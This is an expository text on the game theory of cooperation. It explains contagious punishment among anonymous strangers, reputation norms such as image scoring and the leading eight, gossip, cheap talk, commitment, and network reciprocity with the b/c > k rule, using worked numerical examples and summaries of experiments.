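Just two students made the best choice in every round, so doubt wasn't the only obstacle. Students cooperated in 48% of first rounds, when the best plan was to cooperate in 33%. They probably weren't being kind to a program, so some of the cooperation in one-shot games between people may also be a mistake. About half the students cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game, which was pointless because the program never cooperated again after a student defected.

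Others started by cooperating and defected later, apparently trying to guess which round would be the last. Duffy and colleagues call this sniping. It raises a player's earnings only if the guess is right, and the chance that the game would continue was the same after every round. Students who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning earned more and made fewer pointless attempts to return to cooperation, but they also sniped more often. In a game between people, sniping could end cooperation that neither player had a reason to abandon.

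### How distrust can deter defection among strangers

Suppose players are matched each round with a new random partner whom they can't identify, so nobody can single out a defector for punishment. Kandori (1992) and Ellison (1994) showed that cooperation can still be an equilibrium if players punish everyone. In the simplest version, each player cooperates until a partner defects and then defects against everybody. One defection therefore spreads from pair to pair until it comes back to the player who started it. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) reviews this work.

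Four people play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Ann defects against Ben in round one and earns 3. Ben will now defect against anyone. In round two, Ann and Ben meet each other with probability 1/3, in which case nobody else starts defecting that round. Otherwise each defects against one of the other two, Ann earns another 3, and nobody cooperates from then on. Ann earns at most 6 in total this way, whereas she would earn 2 in every round if the group kept cooperating.

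To make permanent defection unprofitable, w must be at least 0.33 for a fixed pair, 0.54 in this group, 0.61 in a group of six and 0.72 in a group of 14. The threshold rises with group size because punishment takes longer to reach the defector. It rises gradually because the number of distrustful players roughly doubles each round at first. Wolitzky notes that the threat of punishment can work as long as the expected number of rounds is large compared with the logarithm of the population size.

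Players must also be willing to carry out the punishment. A patient player who sees the first defection may prefer to keep cooperating, because this slows the spread of distrust and leaves more cooperative partners for later. Ellison solved this by making the punishment milder, for example by letting a random public signal occasionally restart cooperation. If the punishment is only just severe enough to deter a first defection, a player who has already seen one does better by defecting too.

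### Why contagion is fragile

With the simplest version of the rule, a single mistake can destroy cooperation throughout the group. If each player errs in 1% of rounds, a group of 14 has only a 24% chance of playing ten rounds without a mistake, compared with 82% for a fixed pair. Ellison's restarts solve this problem if mistakes are rare enough for the size of the group. But in a very large population with the same error rate, somebody errs in almost every round.

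Cooperation is even harder to sustain when a few people always defect. Wolitzky describes a result he proved with Takuo Sugaya for populations in which each person has a small, independent chance of being a permanent defector. If the population is large enough, average payoffs in every equilibrium are close to those of mutual defection, however patient the other players are. The number of permanent defectors varies by chance, so one more makes almost no difference to how the population behaves. An ordinary player can therefore act like a permanent defector and lose very little future cooperation.

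Recognizing partners helps only if the same people meet often. Players can then treat each relationship as a separate repeated game and defect only against those who have defected against them. But Sugaya and Wolitzky find that if the population is so large that any two people rarely meet again, permanent defectors undermine cooperation just as they do under anonymity. To cooperate, players would need to learn about a partner from others, through gossip or a record of past behaviour.

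### Experiments with changing partners

Two experiments published in 2009 tested whether anonymous strangers cooperate, and their results seem to disagree. Duffy and Ochs had people in groups of six and 14 play with a random partner each round. Players saw only what their current partner did. After a little practice, they cooperated about as rarely as people in one-shot games. Players with fixed partners, under the same payoffs and w, became slightly more cooperative with experience. Dal Bó, citing an early draft, gives cooperation rates of 55% with fixed partners and 6% with changing ones.

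Camera and Casari (2009) concluded in *Cooperation among Strangers under the Shadow of the Future* that anonymous strangers can sustain cooperation. In groups of four, first-round cooperation stayed steady from game to game and was somewhat higher than the pooled data would predict even for fixed pairs. In groups of 14, first-round cooperation was lower and closer to one-shot levels, though these groups supplied data from only one game.

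Both experiments used payoffs equivalent to those of a donation game, so we can compare them directly. In the table, the w needed is the lowest w at which permanent defection earns no more than following the contagious rule, if everyone else follows that rule.

| Experiment | Group size | b/c | w used | w needed | Average meetings with each partner per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy and Ochs | 6 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.0 |
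| Duffy and Ochs | 14 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.8 |
| Camera and Casari | 4 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 6.7 |
| Camera and Casari | 14 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.5 |

The contagious threat could have worked in all four groups, but by far the widest margin was in the groups of four, where players could also expect to meet each partner almost seven times. Small groups are also less likely to include someone who starts the spread of distrust. If one person in ten always defects, a group of four has a 66% chance of containing no such person, and a group of 14 has a 23% chance. Few players followed an equilibrium that required great trust in many people, so the difference between the experiments resembles the one between fixed pairs with low and high confidence thresholds.

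The favourable payoffs may also have encouraged cooperation unrelated to contagion. Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled estimates imply that 28% of people would cooperate in their seventh one-shot game with Camera and Casari's payoffs, compared with 17% with Duffy and Ochs's. Camera and colleagues later classified 34% of strategies as unconditional cooperation, which punishes nobody, and another 34% as grim or tit-for-tat, which respond to defection in a way that could deter it.

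Payoffs, w and group size all differed between the two experiments, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Contagious punishment is most likely to work in very small groups with a lot to gain from cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette point out in their survey that groups that small are unlikely to be anonymous outside the laboratory.

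## What a player can know about a stranger beforehand

Two players who will never meet again can still base their choices on how each has treated other people, as buyers do when they read an online seller's reviews. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. For example, Carla helps Ann because she saw or heard that Ann had helped Ben. Reputations also let players refuse help only to those who defect, whereas strangers without reputations can respond to a defection only by defecting against everyone, as in contagious punishment.

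### How often players must know a reputation

Suppose each pair plays a single donation game, and each player knows the partner's reputation with probability q before choosing. Discriminating helpers refuse to help partners they know to be defectors and help everyone else. The table shows what the player on the left earns when b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.5.

| | Partner discriminates | Partner always defects |
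|---|---|---|
| **Discriminate** | b − c = 2 | −c(1 − q) = −0.5 |
| **Always defect** | b(1 − q) = 1.5 | 0 |

When nearly everyone is a discriminating helper, a defector gets help only from partners who don't know her reputation. She earns less than the others if b(1 − q) < b − c, which simplifies to

q > c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, discriminating helpers therefore resist defectors if they know the reputations of more than a third of their partners. At q = 0.5, a defector earns 1.5 while the others earn 2. At q = 0.2, a defector earns 2.4, so defection spreads.

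This condition has the same form as the condition for repeated encounters, w > c/b. Indirect reciprocity is also just as hard to start, because discriminating helpers earn more than defectors only when their share of the population exceeds the same threshold as for tit-for-tat, with q in place of w. At q = 0.5, for example, the threshold is 50%.

A player who sees only half of someone's acts can still form an opinion of her. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* models reputations and help as values on a continuous scale. In this model, missed observations mainly affect how fast opinions settle, not whether cooperation is stable.

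The derivation also assumes that people can tell from a reputation whether someone is a discriminating helper or a defector. But observers see only actions, and a discriminating helper who refuses to help a defector acts just as a defector would.

### Why counting good deeds isn't enough

In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a simple record called image scoring. A player's score rises by one point each time she helps and falls by one each time she refuses, and others help her only if her score is positive (Milinski 2016, *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*). In the simplest version, only the last act counts, so helping earns a good reputation and refusing a bad one.

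Suppose everyone uses this version of image scoring and knows every record, with b = 3 and c = 1. Ann, who has a good reputation, meets a known defector. If she refuses to help, she saves 1, but her reputation turns bad and her next partner withholds help worth 3. If she helps, she loses 1 but keeps her good reputation, so she does better by helping everyone. But if enough players do this, defectors get help too, and defecting becomes the better choice. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, describe this as an inconsistency in image scoring, since players who follow the rule and refuse to help defectors harm their own reputations.

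A single mistake can start a chain of refusals. If Ann accidentally fails to help someone, Ben refuses to help Ann, which gives Ben a bad reputation, so Carla refuses to help Ben. Ann can restore her reputation by helping her next partner, but the refusals continue. If observers sometimes mistake good reputations for bad ones, and bad for good equally often, players end up helping each other only half the time, however rare the errors are. Tit-for-tat players have the same problem in very long games. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* credits Leimar and Hammerstein, and Panchanathan and Boyd, with showing that errors prevent image scoring from stabilizing cooperation.

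One solution is to also help some people with bad reputations. If players do so with probability f, a good reputation raises a player's expected payoff in the next meeting by b(1 − f). Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c, so the gain and loss are equal when f = 1 − c/b, or two thirds with b = 3 and c = 1. This is also the highest probability with which generous tit-for-tat players can forgive. Schmid and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such generous scoring can be stable.

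### Judging the reason for a refusal

Another solution is to consider whom a player refused to help. Under Robert Sugden's standing rule, everyone starts in good standing, and a player loses it by failing to help someone else in good standing. Refusing to help someone in bad standing doesn't lower a player's own standing.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for all the rules of this type that sustain cooperation. In their model, observers judge a player by what she did, her reputation and her partner's reputation. This allows 256 ways of judging, which Ohtsuki and Iwasa combined with 16 ways of acting. Only eight of the 4,096 combinations both kept cooperation high in the donation game and resisted invasion by other ways of acting. Researchers call them the leading eight. The table, adapted from *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), shows what they have in common.

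| Player's reputation | Partner's reputation | Player should | New reputation if she helps | New reputation if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuse | Varies | Good |
| Bad | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Varies | Varies | Varies |

Three of the judgements can go either way, which gives eight norms. The action in the last row follows from the judgements beside it. The player should help if helping earns her a good reputation and refusing earns her a bad one, and otherwise she should refuse. All eight norms fix the main flaw of image scoring, because a player in good standing keeps her good reputation when she refuses to help someone in bad standing.

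One of the eight norms, consistent standing, requires players in good standing to help only others in good standing, and players in bad standing to help everyone. Players who do what the norm requires are in good standing afterwards, and all others are in bad standing. The main cases below assume that b = 3, c = 1, and both players choose at once.

- **Two players in good standing meet.** Both help, earn 2 and stay in good standing.
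- **Ann defects against Ben, who is in good standing.** Ann earns 3 and falls into bad standing. Ben loses 1 but stays in good standing.
- **Ann then meets Carla, who is in good standing.** Carla refuses to help, earns 3 and stays in good standing. Ann helps, loses 1 and returns to good standing. Over the two meetings Ann has earned 2, whereas she would have earned 4 by cooperating both times.
- **Two players in bad standing meet.** Both help, and both return to good standing.
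- **Dan always defects.** He stays in bad standing, so players in good standing refuse to help him. He gets help only from the few who are in bad standing themselves.
- **Eve helps everyone, including Dan.** She loses 1 by helping him and falls into bad standing, so her next partner probably refuses to help her.

Eve's case matters because unconditional cooperators can spread by chance among tit-for-tat players, which lets defectors spread too. Under consistent standing, unconditional cooperators earn less than players who follow the norm, as long as some players are in bad standing for them to help.

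A good reputation is valuable only to players who care about later meetings. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* models agents who learn from experience which actions earn higher payoffs. With full information and very rare errors, the leading eight are stable among these agents only if γ > c/b, where γ is how much an agent values a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. Players must therefore expect to meet someone again, though not necessarily the same partner.

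### Which norms work in other dilemmas

Ohtsuki and Iwasa tested their norms only in the donation game. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) tested 1,048,576 combinations of acting and judging in prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games and stag hunts where mutual cooperation gives the highest joint payoff. Its observers could also consider what the partner did in the same meeting.

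With error rates of 2%, 1,024 combinations were both highly cooperative and highly stable. In all of them, players in good standing help only others in good standing. Observers give a good reputation to exactly those players who follow the strategy, at least when the partner follows it too. Peña and colleagues call such norms consistent. Under an inconsistent norm, some players who deviate from the strategy get good reputations at least as often as those who follow it, so discriminating helpers can't direct their help to one another.

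Only two of the leading eight norms, consistent standing and stern judging, are consistent. Stern judging requires everyone, whatever their own standing, to help partners in good standing and refuse to help the rest. All eight norms resist invasion in every prisoner's dilemma, but the other six fail to do so in many snowdrift games or stag hunts. For example, four of them approve of helping a partner in bad standing, which lets unconditional cooperators invade in stag hunts.

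Stern judging also has a weakness, because it requires two players in bad standing to defect against each other. In some snowdrift games, a player who cooperates instead does better, even though she needs longer to regain her good standing. Peña and colleagues proved that a cooperative norm is stable in all the dilemmas they considered only if it is consistent and requires players in bad standing to cooperate with everyone. Consistent standing is the simplest norm of this kind. The proof assumes that players never fail to help when they intend to and that observers very rarely misjudge.

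Under some of the other consistent norms, players in bad standing must defect against everyone, and doing so restores their good standing. Peña and colleagues compare this to honour cultures, in which people regain respect by retaliating rather than apologizing. Such norms are stable in every snowdrift game and stag hunt in the study, but not in prisoner's dilemmas where 2R < T + P. In the donation game, this condition holds when b is less than 2c.

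In these tests, players can change how they act but not the norm they judge by. A norm that passes could therefore still be replaced by another norm, or by a mixture of norms. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* criticizes the usual assumption that everybody shares one norm, because people in experiments judge by different norms.

The models also assume that everyone agrees on each player's reputation, as if a single observer judged every meeting and announced the verdict. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) worked out all the stable norms under this assumption, allowing for several kinds of error, but they call the assumption a strong idealization.

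### When observers disagree

A single misreading can spread disagreement among people who all follow the same norm. Suppose Ann helps someone, but Ben misreads this as a refusal and decides that she is in bad standing. Ben later refuses to help Ann and thinks he is justified. Carla, who still thinks well of Ann, sees an unjustified refusal and decides that Ben is in bad standing. When Carla then refuses to help Ben, people who think well of him decide that she is in bad standing too.

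Schmid and colleagues measured how observers' errors affect reputations in a simulated population of 90 players. A third followed the standing norm, one of the leading eight, a third always helped and a third always defected. Without errors, the norm's followers all thought well of each other and badly of defectors. When observers misread 5% of acts, the followers thought badly of each other 11.6% of the time and well of defectors 7.5% of the time. The first figure is more than twice the error rate because each disagreement leads to others.

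Cooperation can collapse as a result. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) found that most of the leading eight norms fail to evolve when observers judge privately and make errors, and that the rest can't sustain full cooperation. *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* (Okada, Sasaki and Nakai, 2017) also found that private judgement makes cooperation unstable and reduces the number of norms that can maintain it.

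In Schmid and colleagues' evolutionary simulations, 50 players could follow one of the leading eight norms, always help or always defect. Helping gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up, and players saw 90% of others' acts and misread 5% of those. When the standing norm was available, defectors made up 65.8% of the population on average, the norm's followers 30% and unconditional helpers 4.3%. Unconditional helpers tended to replace the norm's followers, defectors replaced the unconditional helpers, and the norm's followers occasionally replaced the defectors. Consistent standing was the only norm whose followers ever averaged more than half of the population. Cooperation didn't evolve at all with five of the other norms, including stern judging.

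Stern judging does so badly because an observer who disagrees with a player about her partner judges her wrongly. If Ann helps Ben because she thinks well of him, an observer who thinks badly of Ben condemns her for it. When observers judge independently, disagreements spread until each person, whether helper or defector, looks good to half the population and bad to the other half. This happens however rare the misjudgements are, as long as players always act as they intend. Reputations then contain no information, so the population ends up defecting whatever the benefits and costs of helping, as Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023) note in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*.

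### Why generosity doesn't settle disagreements

Since generosity helps tit-for-tat players recover from mistakes, Schmid and colleagues tested whether it would help here. Generous players could sometimes judge someone to be good when the norm prescribed a bad reputation, or help someone when the norm prescribed refusal.

Generous judging made matters worse. In the population of 90, it led followers of the standing norm to disagree even when nobody misread anything. If Ben privately forgives a defector and helps him, people who haven't forgiven the defector may think badly of Ben, and Ben may think badly of them for refusing to help. With 5% errors and 5% generosity, followers of the norm thought badly of each other 12.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without generosity, and well of defectors 13.9% of the time, up from 7.5%. In the evolutionary simulations, the average share of defectors rose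 from 65.8% to 78.6%.

Generous helping did less damage because everyone can see it. It slightly reduced disagreement, with the norm's followers thinking badly of each other 10.9% of the time. But it also gave more help to defectors, whose average share in the evolutionary simulations rose to 67.0%. Only one of the leading eight norms did better with generous helping. Its followers increased from 24.3% to 27.4% of the population, and the best level of generosity was about 8%. Even then, defectors remained the most common type.

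Under several of the leading eight norms, a player who helps someone in bad standing risks her own reputation, on top of what she gives up to help. A generous tit-for-tat player in a repeated two-player game loses only what she gives up to help.

### Gossip and shared judgement

Gossip works better because it makes people agree. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, people first judge each other privately and then gossip for several rounds. In each round, everyone asks a randomly chosen peer about each member of the population and adopts the peer's opinion. People can instead consult a shared source with some probability. A formula converts an amount of peer gossip into the probability of consulting the source that has the same effect on cooperation.

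The next table, calculated from Kawakatsu and colleagues' formulas, gives the minimum that stern judging needs to resist defectors in a population of 100 where people misjudge 2% of acts and fail to help 2% of the time when they intend to.

| b/c | Rounds of gossip | Chance of consulting the shared source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 51 | 63% |
| 3 | 21 | 43% |
| 5 | 12 | 33% |

A modest amount of gossip can therefore sustain a norm that fails completely without it. But the minimum amount of gossip needed to make cooperation stable doesn't make it common. At b/c = 3, the same equations imply that discriminating helpers think well of each other only about 60% of the time after 21 rounds of gossip, and that reaching 90% takes about 99 rounds. Defection also remains stable, so gossip doesn't explain how cooperation gets started.

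The shared source helps because those who consult it make the same mistakes. It doesn't need to be better informed than they are, and in the model it is a random member of the population, as error-prone as everyone else. If everyone always consults it, reputations are fully public. Judging Ann by her own opinion of her partner, instead of the observer's, has a similar effect because it removes the disagreement about the partner.

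Biased gossip can help or hurt cooperation, depending on the direction and size of the bias. The model holds bias fixed, though, and doesn't cover whether individuals would gain by lying about others.

### Graded scores

The leading eight norms divide everyone into good and bad, so a single mistake can reverse a reputation. With graded scores, players help anyone whose score is above a threshold. If Ann has 4 points and the threshold is 1, someone who mistakes one of her good acts for a bad one lowers her score to 3 and still helps her. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) found that such scores can keep cooperation stable even when information is imperfect.

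However, if Ann's reputation barely changes after one accidental refusal, it also barely changes after one deliberate refusal. In the continuous model mentioned earlier, cooperation needs a higher ratio of benefit to cost when reputation depends only weakly on behaviour, or when help depends only weakly on reputation. Reputations must therefore change slowly enough that occasional mistakes do little harm, but fast enough to deter defection.

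### What people do with records

Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski tested whether people help strangers who have helped others. They had eight groups of ten Swiss students play a game under pseudonyms. On each turn, one student could pay 2 francs to give another student 4. The potential giver saw all of the other student's earlier decisions to give or refuse, and knew that the other student would never be able to repay the gift. Each student had six turns to give and six to receive. In seven of the eight groups, students who received money had better records of giving, on average, than those who did not.

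This result fits both image scoring and standing, so Milinski and colleagues ran another experiment to tell them apart. Each of the 23 groups had six ordinary participants and one player secretly instructed never to help. Under standing, refusing to help this player should not make participants less likely to receive help themselves. But others refused to help them far more often than standing predicts, and almost as often as image scoring predicts. Participants seemed to expect this, since they made up for refusing this player by refusing other people less often.

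Milinski suggests that people use scores because standing requires too much information. To know whether Ann's refusal was justified, Ben needs to know whether her partner was in good standing, which depends on whether that partner's own refusals were justified, and so on. By contrast, if Ben misses a few acts by someone with a score of 15, he can still tell that her record is good. But this can't directly explain the experiment's result, because participants had watched every decision. They may have brought a habit with them from everyday life, where information is less complete.

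The experiment also seems to conflict with Peña and colleagues' prediction that people should judge others by the standard they follow themselves. Participants refused to help the permanent defector but penalized others who also refused. This isn't a strong test of the theory, because 16 rounds give a group little time to settle on a norm, but it suggests that the norms that work best in models aren't necessarily the ones people use.

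Reputation also affects contributions to a common pot. In another experiment that Milinski reviews, groups of six alternated between a helping game and a game in which they could contribute to a pot that benefited everyone. Contributions stayed high at first, because people who had not contributed received less help in the next helping round. Contributions collapsed when the experimenters announced that there would be no more helping rounds.

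Semmann and colleagues gave each participant two pseudonyms, only one of which would also identify them in the helping game. Participants in 20 groups of six contributed much more under that name than under the other, so at least part of what they gave was an investment in their reputations rather than kindness.

Gossip can have this effect without a public record. Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, had people play a four-round group game in which some could send notes about group members to those members' future partners. The option to send notes raised cooperation and individual earnings. The option to pay to reduce someone else's earnings lowered individual earnings and had no overall effect on cooperation, although it raised cooperation in the last two rounds.

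Kawakatsu and colleagues cite laboratory and field research in which people cooperated more when they believed that their peers gossiped about them. A field experiment could test the effect of visibility directly by inviting residents of a housing complex to join a programme that benefits everyone, using sign-up sheets in shared areas. Some sheets would ask for names, so neighbours could see who had joined, while others would ask only for a code. If more people signed the sheets that asked for names, this would suggest that they care about being seen. But neighbours meet repeatedly, so some of the effect could come from direct reciprocity.

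### Labels that defectors can copy

A player may notice a stranger's accent, uniform or badge even without a record of the stranger's past behaviour. Suppose cooperators wear a green badge and help only others who wear one. With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each when they meet, and a defector without a badge gets nothing from them. But a defector who wears the badge earns 3 from meeting a cooperator, so defectors who copy the badge spread.

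An imperfect label can support cooperation if it is accurate enough, but it becomes less accurate as defectors copy it. The badge would keep working if wearing it lowered a defector's payoff by more than 1 per meeting and didn't lower a cooperator's payoff at all. Otherwise the label needs to be hard to fake for some other reason.

### Promises without enforcement

Game theorists call a promise cheap talk if making it doesn't affect a player's payoff and nothing enforces it. Anyone can make such a promise, including a player who plans to defect. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (Song, Ogbo and colleagues, 2026) models players who can announce that they will cooperate or stay silent before a one-shot donation game. There are eight strategies, each specifying whether a player makes the announcement, whether they cooperate with partners who make it, and whether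 they cooperate with partners who don't. Strategies that respond to the partner's announcement may also have a lower payoff to account for the effort of reasoning.

In well-mixed populations, defectors did best under most conditions. Players who make the announcement and cooperate only with others who make it can resist silent defectors, but not defectors who make it falsely. When selection was strong and reasoning lowered a player's payoff, the population ended up with defectors who stayed silent and ignored what others announced.

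Cheap talk worked much better when players interacted only with fixed neighbours on a grid. In that setting, the outcome depended on the cost of reasoning. In a fairly severe dilemma with intermediate costs, false announcers exploited those who trusted them, and cooperation fell. At somewhat higher costs, lying was no longer profitable and cooperation recovered, but at still higher costs cooperation collapsed completely.

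Song and colleagues note a similar limit in laboratory experiments, where promises initially raise cooperation in one-shot games but the effect fades with experience unless the same players meet repeatedly. Promises therefore seem to need other support, such as fixed neighbours or repeated encounters.

### Commitments that bind or can be detected

Players can make a promise credible by reducing what they would gain from breaking it. If Ann hands over a deposit of 2 that she gets back only if she cooperates, she saves 1 by defecting but loses the deposit. She then does better to cooperate even if she never meets her partner again, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma for her. The deposit must be held by someone who can observe her choice and whom both players trust.

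A person's character can also serve as a commitment. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, develop the economist Robert Frank's idea that moral feelings evolved because they commit people to acts that would otherwise not be in their interest. Such commitment can work without repeated meetings or relatedness, but only if others can tell who is committed.

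In the trust game, a sender has €10 and can keep it or pass it to a receiver, who gets three times as much. The receiver can then keep the €30 or send back any part of it. As in Efferson and colleagues' game, a sender who expects a selfish response sends nothing, and the receiver earns nothing. If the sender can see that the receiver is honest and will send back half, the sender passes on the €10 and each ends up with €15. Sending back half costs the receiver €15, but the receiver still earns €15 more than one whom the sender expects to be selfish.

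A sender who can't tell which receivers are honest gains on average only if more than two thirds of them are. Dishonest receivers would then earn €30 and honest ones €15, so dishonesty would spread until senders stopped sending. Honesty can therefore survive only if it is at least partly visible. Milinski describes research on one possible sign, the Duchenne smile, which is hard to produce on purpose. When the stakes were high, receivers who had decided to return money were very likely to smile this way.

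Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that commitment may explain why humans cooperate more than other apes. Hunter-gatherers are about as closely related to their group members as chimpanzees and gorillas are to theirs, and humans don't meet the same partners more often than other apes do. But humans depend more on plans in which one person acts first and relies on another to follow through. This comparison gives good reason to doubt that relatedness and repetition fully explain the difference in cooperation, but it doesn't show that commitment explains the rest, since humans also have language and can gossip.

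Commitment doesn't always lead to cooperation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. A responder who visibly can't bear unfairness will receive better offers than one who accepts anything. She gets a larger share, but the total doesn't grow, and when she rejects an offer, both players lose.

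## How fixed neighbours protect cooperators

Reciprocity and reputation work only if players remember or learn what others have done and respond to it. Cooperators can do well without any of this if players interact with the same few neighbours and copy only them, because copying puts cooperators next to each other. Biologists call this advantage network reciprocity. In the models below, players help either all their neighbours or none of them, and they change only by copying a neighbour.

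### Clusters on a grid

Martin Nowak and Robert May showed in 1992 that cooperators can survive in this way on a square grid. After every round, each player copied the highest scorer nearby, as in the simulation by Schweitzer and colleagues. With some payoffs, cooperators and defectors coexisted in constantly shifting patterns.

In one example, a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, each player has four neighbours, and a straight border separates a large area of cooperators from a large area of defectors.

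| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator away from the border | 4 | 4 × 3 − 4 = 8 |
| Cooperator at the border | 3 | 3 × 3 − 4 = 5 |
| Defector at the border | 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Defector away from the border | 0 | 0 |

Defectors at the border copy the cooperators beside them, who earn 5. Cooperators at the border don't change, because the cooperators behind them earn 8. The border therefore moves one row into the defectors' area.

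A cluster of cooperators grows only if it is large enough. A lone cooperator earns −4 and switches to defection at once. In a two-by-two block, each cooperator earns 2 while the defectors next to the block earn 3, so the block disappears. A three-by-three block grows because the cooperators in the middle of each side earn 5, more than the defectors next to them. Defection can also spread, since a lone defector among cooperators earns 12 and her four neighbours copy her.

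Schweitzer and colleagues compared payoffs at borders between cooperators and defectors to work out which payoff values lead defectors to take over completely, which let cooperators survive as a minority in small clusters, and which make cooperators the majority. Their results confirmed the critical values that Nowak and May had found by simulation.

### Why b must exceed k times c

These outcomes depend on everyone always copying the top scorer. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found a simpler condition for cooperation to evolve under weak selection. They used death-birth updating, in which a random individual dies at each step and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness. In cultural terms, a random person gives up her strategy and copies one of her neighbours, favouring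 the more successful ones.

The simplest case is a ring, where everyone has two neighbours. Suppose all the cooperators stand in one block, and a player at the edge of the block dies. Her two neighbours, a cooperator and a defector, compete for the empty place. We can ignore what she gave them, because she gave both the same. The cooperator receives b from her other neighbour and loses c for each of her two neighbours, so she nets b − 2c. The defector's other neighbour also defects, so he gets 0. The cooperator is more likely to fill the place if b is more than twice c.

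When everyone has k neighbours, clusters break into complicated shapes, so Ohtsuki and colleagues used an approximation that tracks only pairs of neighbours. Here q_CC is the chance that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates, and q_CD is the chance that a defector's neighbour cooperates.

When a defector copies a cooperator, the new cooperator has at least one cooperating neighbour, the one she copied. On average, (k − 1)q_CD of her other neighbours also cooperate. When a cooperator copies a defector, the population loses a cooperator who had (k − 1)q_CC cooperating neighbours on average. Under weak selection, the two kinds of switch are about equally common, so the number of neighbouring pairs of cooperators settles down when

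1 + (k − 1)q_CD = (k − 1)q_CC

A cooperator therefore has, on average, one more cooperator among its k − 1 other neighbours than a defector has. If k = 4 and half the population cooperates, a cooperator has an average of two cooperators among those three neighbours, and a defector has one.

Now suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty place. Leaving out the help that both received from its last occupant, they earn:

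Cooperator: b(k − 1)q_CC − kc

Defector: b(k − 1)q_CD

The cooperator's lead is b − kc. She gets help from one extra neighbour but pays to help all k of hers. Selection therefore favours cooperation if

b/c > k

With four neighbours and c = 1, cooperators lead by 1 if b = 5 and trail by 1 if b = 3. With b = 3, selection therefore opposes cooperators under death-birth updating, though they can advance on the grid if everyone copies the top scorer. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* shows that the same reasoning works for some games in larger groups if k is the number of groups each player belongs to.

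Selection may favour cooperation only slightly. Suppose 1,000 players each have four neighbours, b = 5, c = 1, and the intensity of selection is 0.0001. Ohtsuki and colleagues' formulas give a lone cooperator a 0.105% chance of taking over and a lone defector a 0.095% chance. If players very rarely switch strategy at random, the population cooperates about 52% of the time in the long run.

### The condition in finite populations

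The rule b/c > k assumes that the population is much larger than k. In simulations of up to 500 players, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that b/c had to be somewhat higher than k, especially in smaller populations. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, give an exact condition for weak selection. If each of N players has k equally close neighbours, selection favours cooperation over defection when

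(N/k − 2)b > (N − 2)c

With N = 100 and k = 4, this becomes 23b > 98c, so b/c must exceed 4.26. The next table shows how this threshold rises with the number of neighbours, keeping N at 100.

| Neighbours (k) | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 4.26 |
| 10 | 12.25 |
| 20 | 32.7 |
| 40 | 196 |
| 50 or more | Selection never favours cooperation |

A well-mixed population corresponds to a complete network, where everyone is a neighbour of everyone else and k = N − 1. After we divide both sides by N − 2, the condition becomes

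−b/(N − 1) > c

This would require c + b/(N − 1), the defectors' lead in a well-mixed population, to be negative, which is impossible because b and c are both positive. The formula therefore gives the earlier result when everyone can meet everyone.

In such dense networks, selection can even favour spite, which means harming others at a loss to oneself. In a population of three where everyone is linked, selection favours giving up 1 unit of payoff per neighbour if each neighbour loses more than 2 as a result. The victims are the spiteful player's only competitors, so harming them improves that player's chances.

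### When neighbours are also competitors

The order of events matters because it determines whom a cooperator competes with. Under birth-death updating, an individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. In the earlier example of a block of cooperators on a ring, with b = 3 and c = 1, the cooperator at the edge has one cooperating neighbour and earns 3 − 2 = 1. The defector beside her, whose only cooperating neighbour is her, earns 3. The defector is therefore more likely to replace the cooperator than to be replaced by her.

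The same thing happens with more neighbours. The cooperator has one more cooperator among her other neighbours than the defector has, but the defector has the cooperator herself as a neighbour. They therefore receive equal help on average, but only the cooperator gives something up by helping. Under weak selection, birth-death updating therefore never favours cooperation, however large b is. The biologist Peter Taylor found a similar cancellation in 1992 in a model where offspring stay close to home, so individuals are surrounded by relatives. The relatives they help also compete with their own offspring for space.

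Under death-birth updating, by contrast, the competitors are two neighbours of the same empty place. They are typically two steps apart, so they don't help each other directly. The table compares several update rules for large populations under weak selection.

| What happens at each step | Selection favours cooperation if |
|---|---|
| A random individual dies, and fitter neighbours are more likely to fill the place | b/c > k |
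| A random individual reproduces, and its offspring is more likely to replace a less fit neighbour | b/c > k |
| A random individual keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, with chances proportional to fitness | b/c > k + 2 |
| A fitter individual is more likely to reproduce, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour | never |
| A less fit individual is more likely to die, and a random neighbour fills the place | never |
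| A random individual compares itself with one random neighbour and may copy them | never |

The third rule is stricter than the first because individuals also compare their neighbours' payoffs with their own. Defectors at the edge of a cluster earn more than the cooperators beside them, so they are less likely to change strategy.

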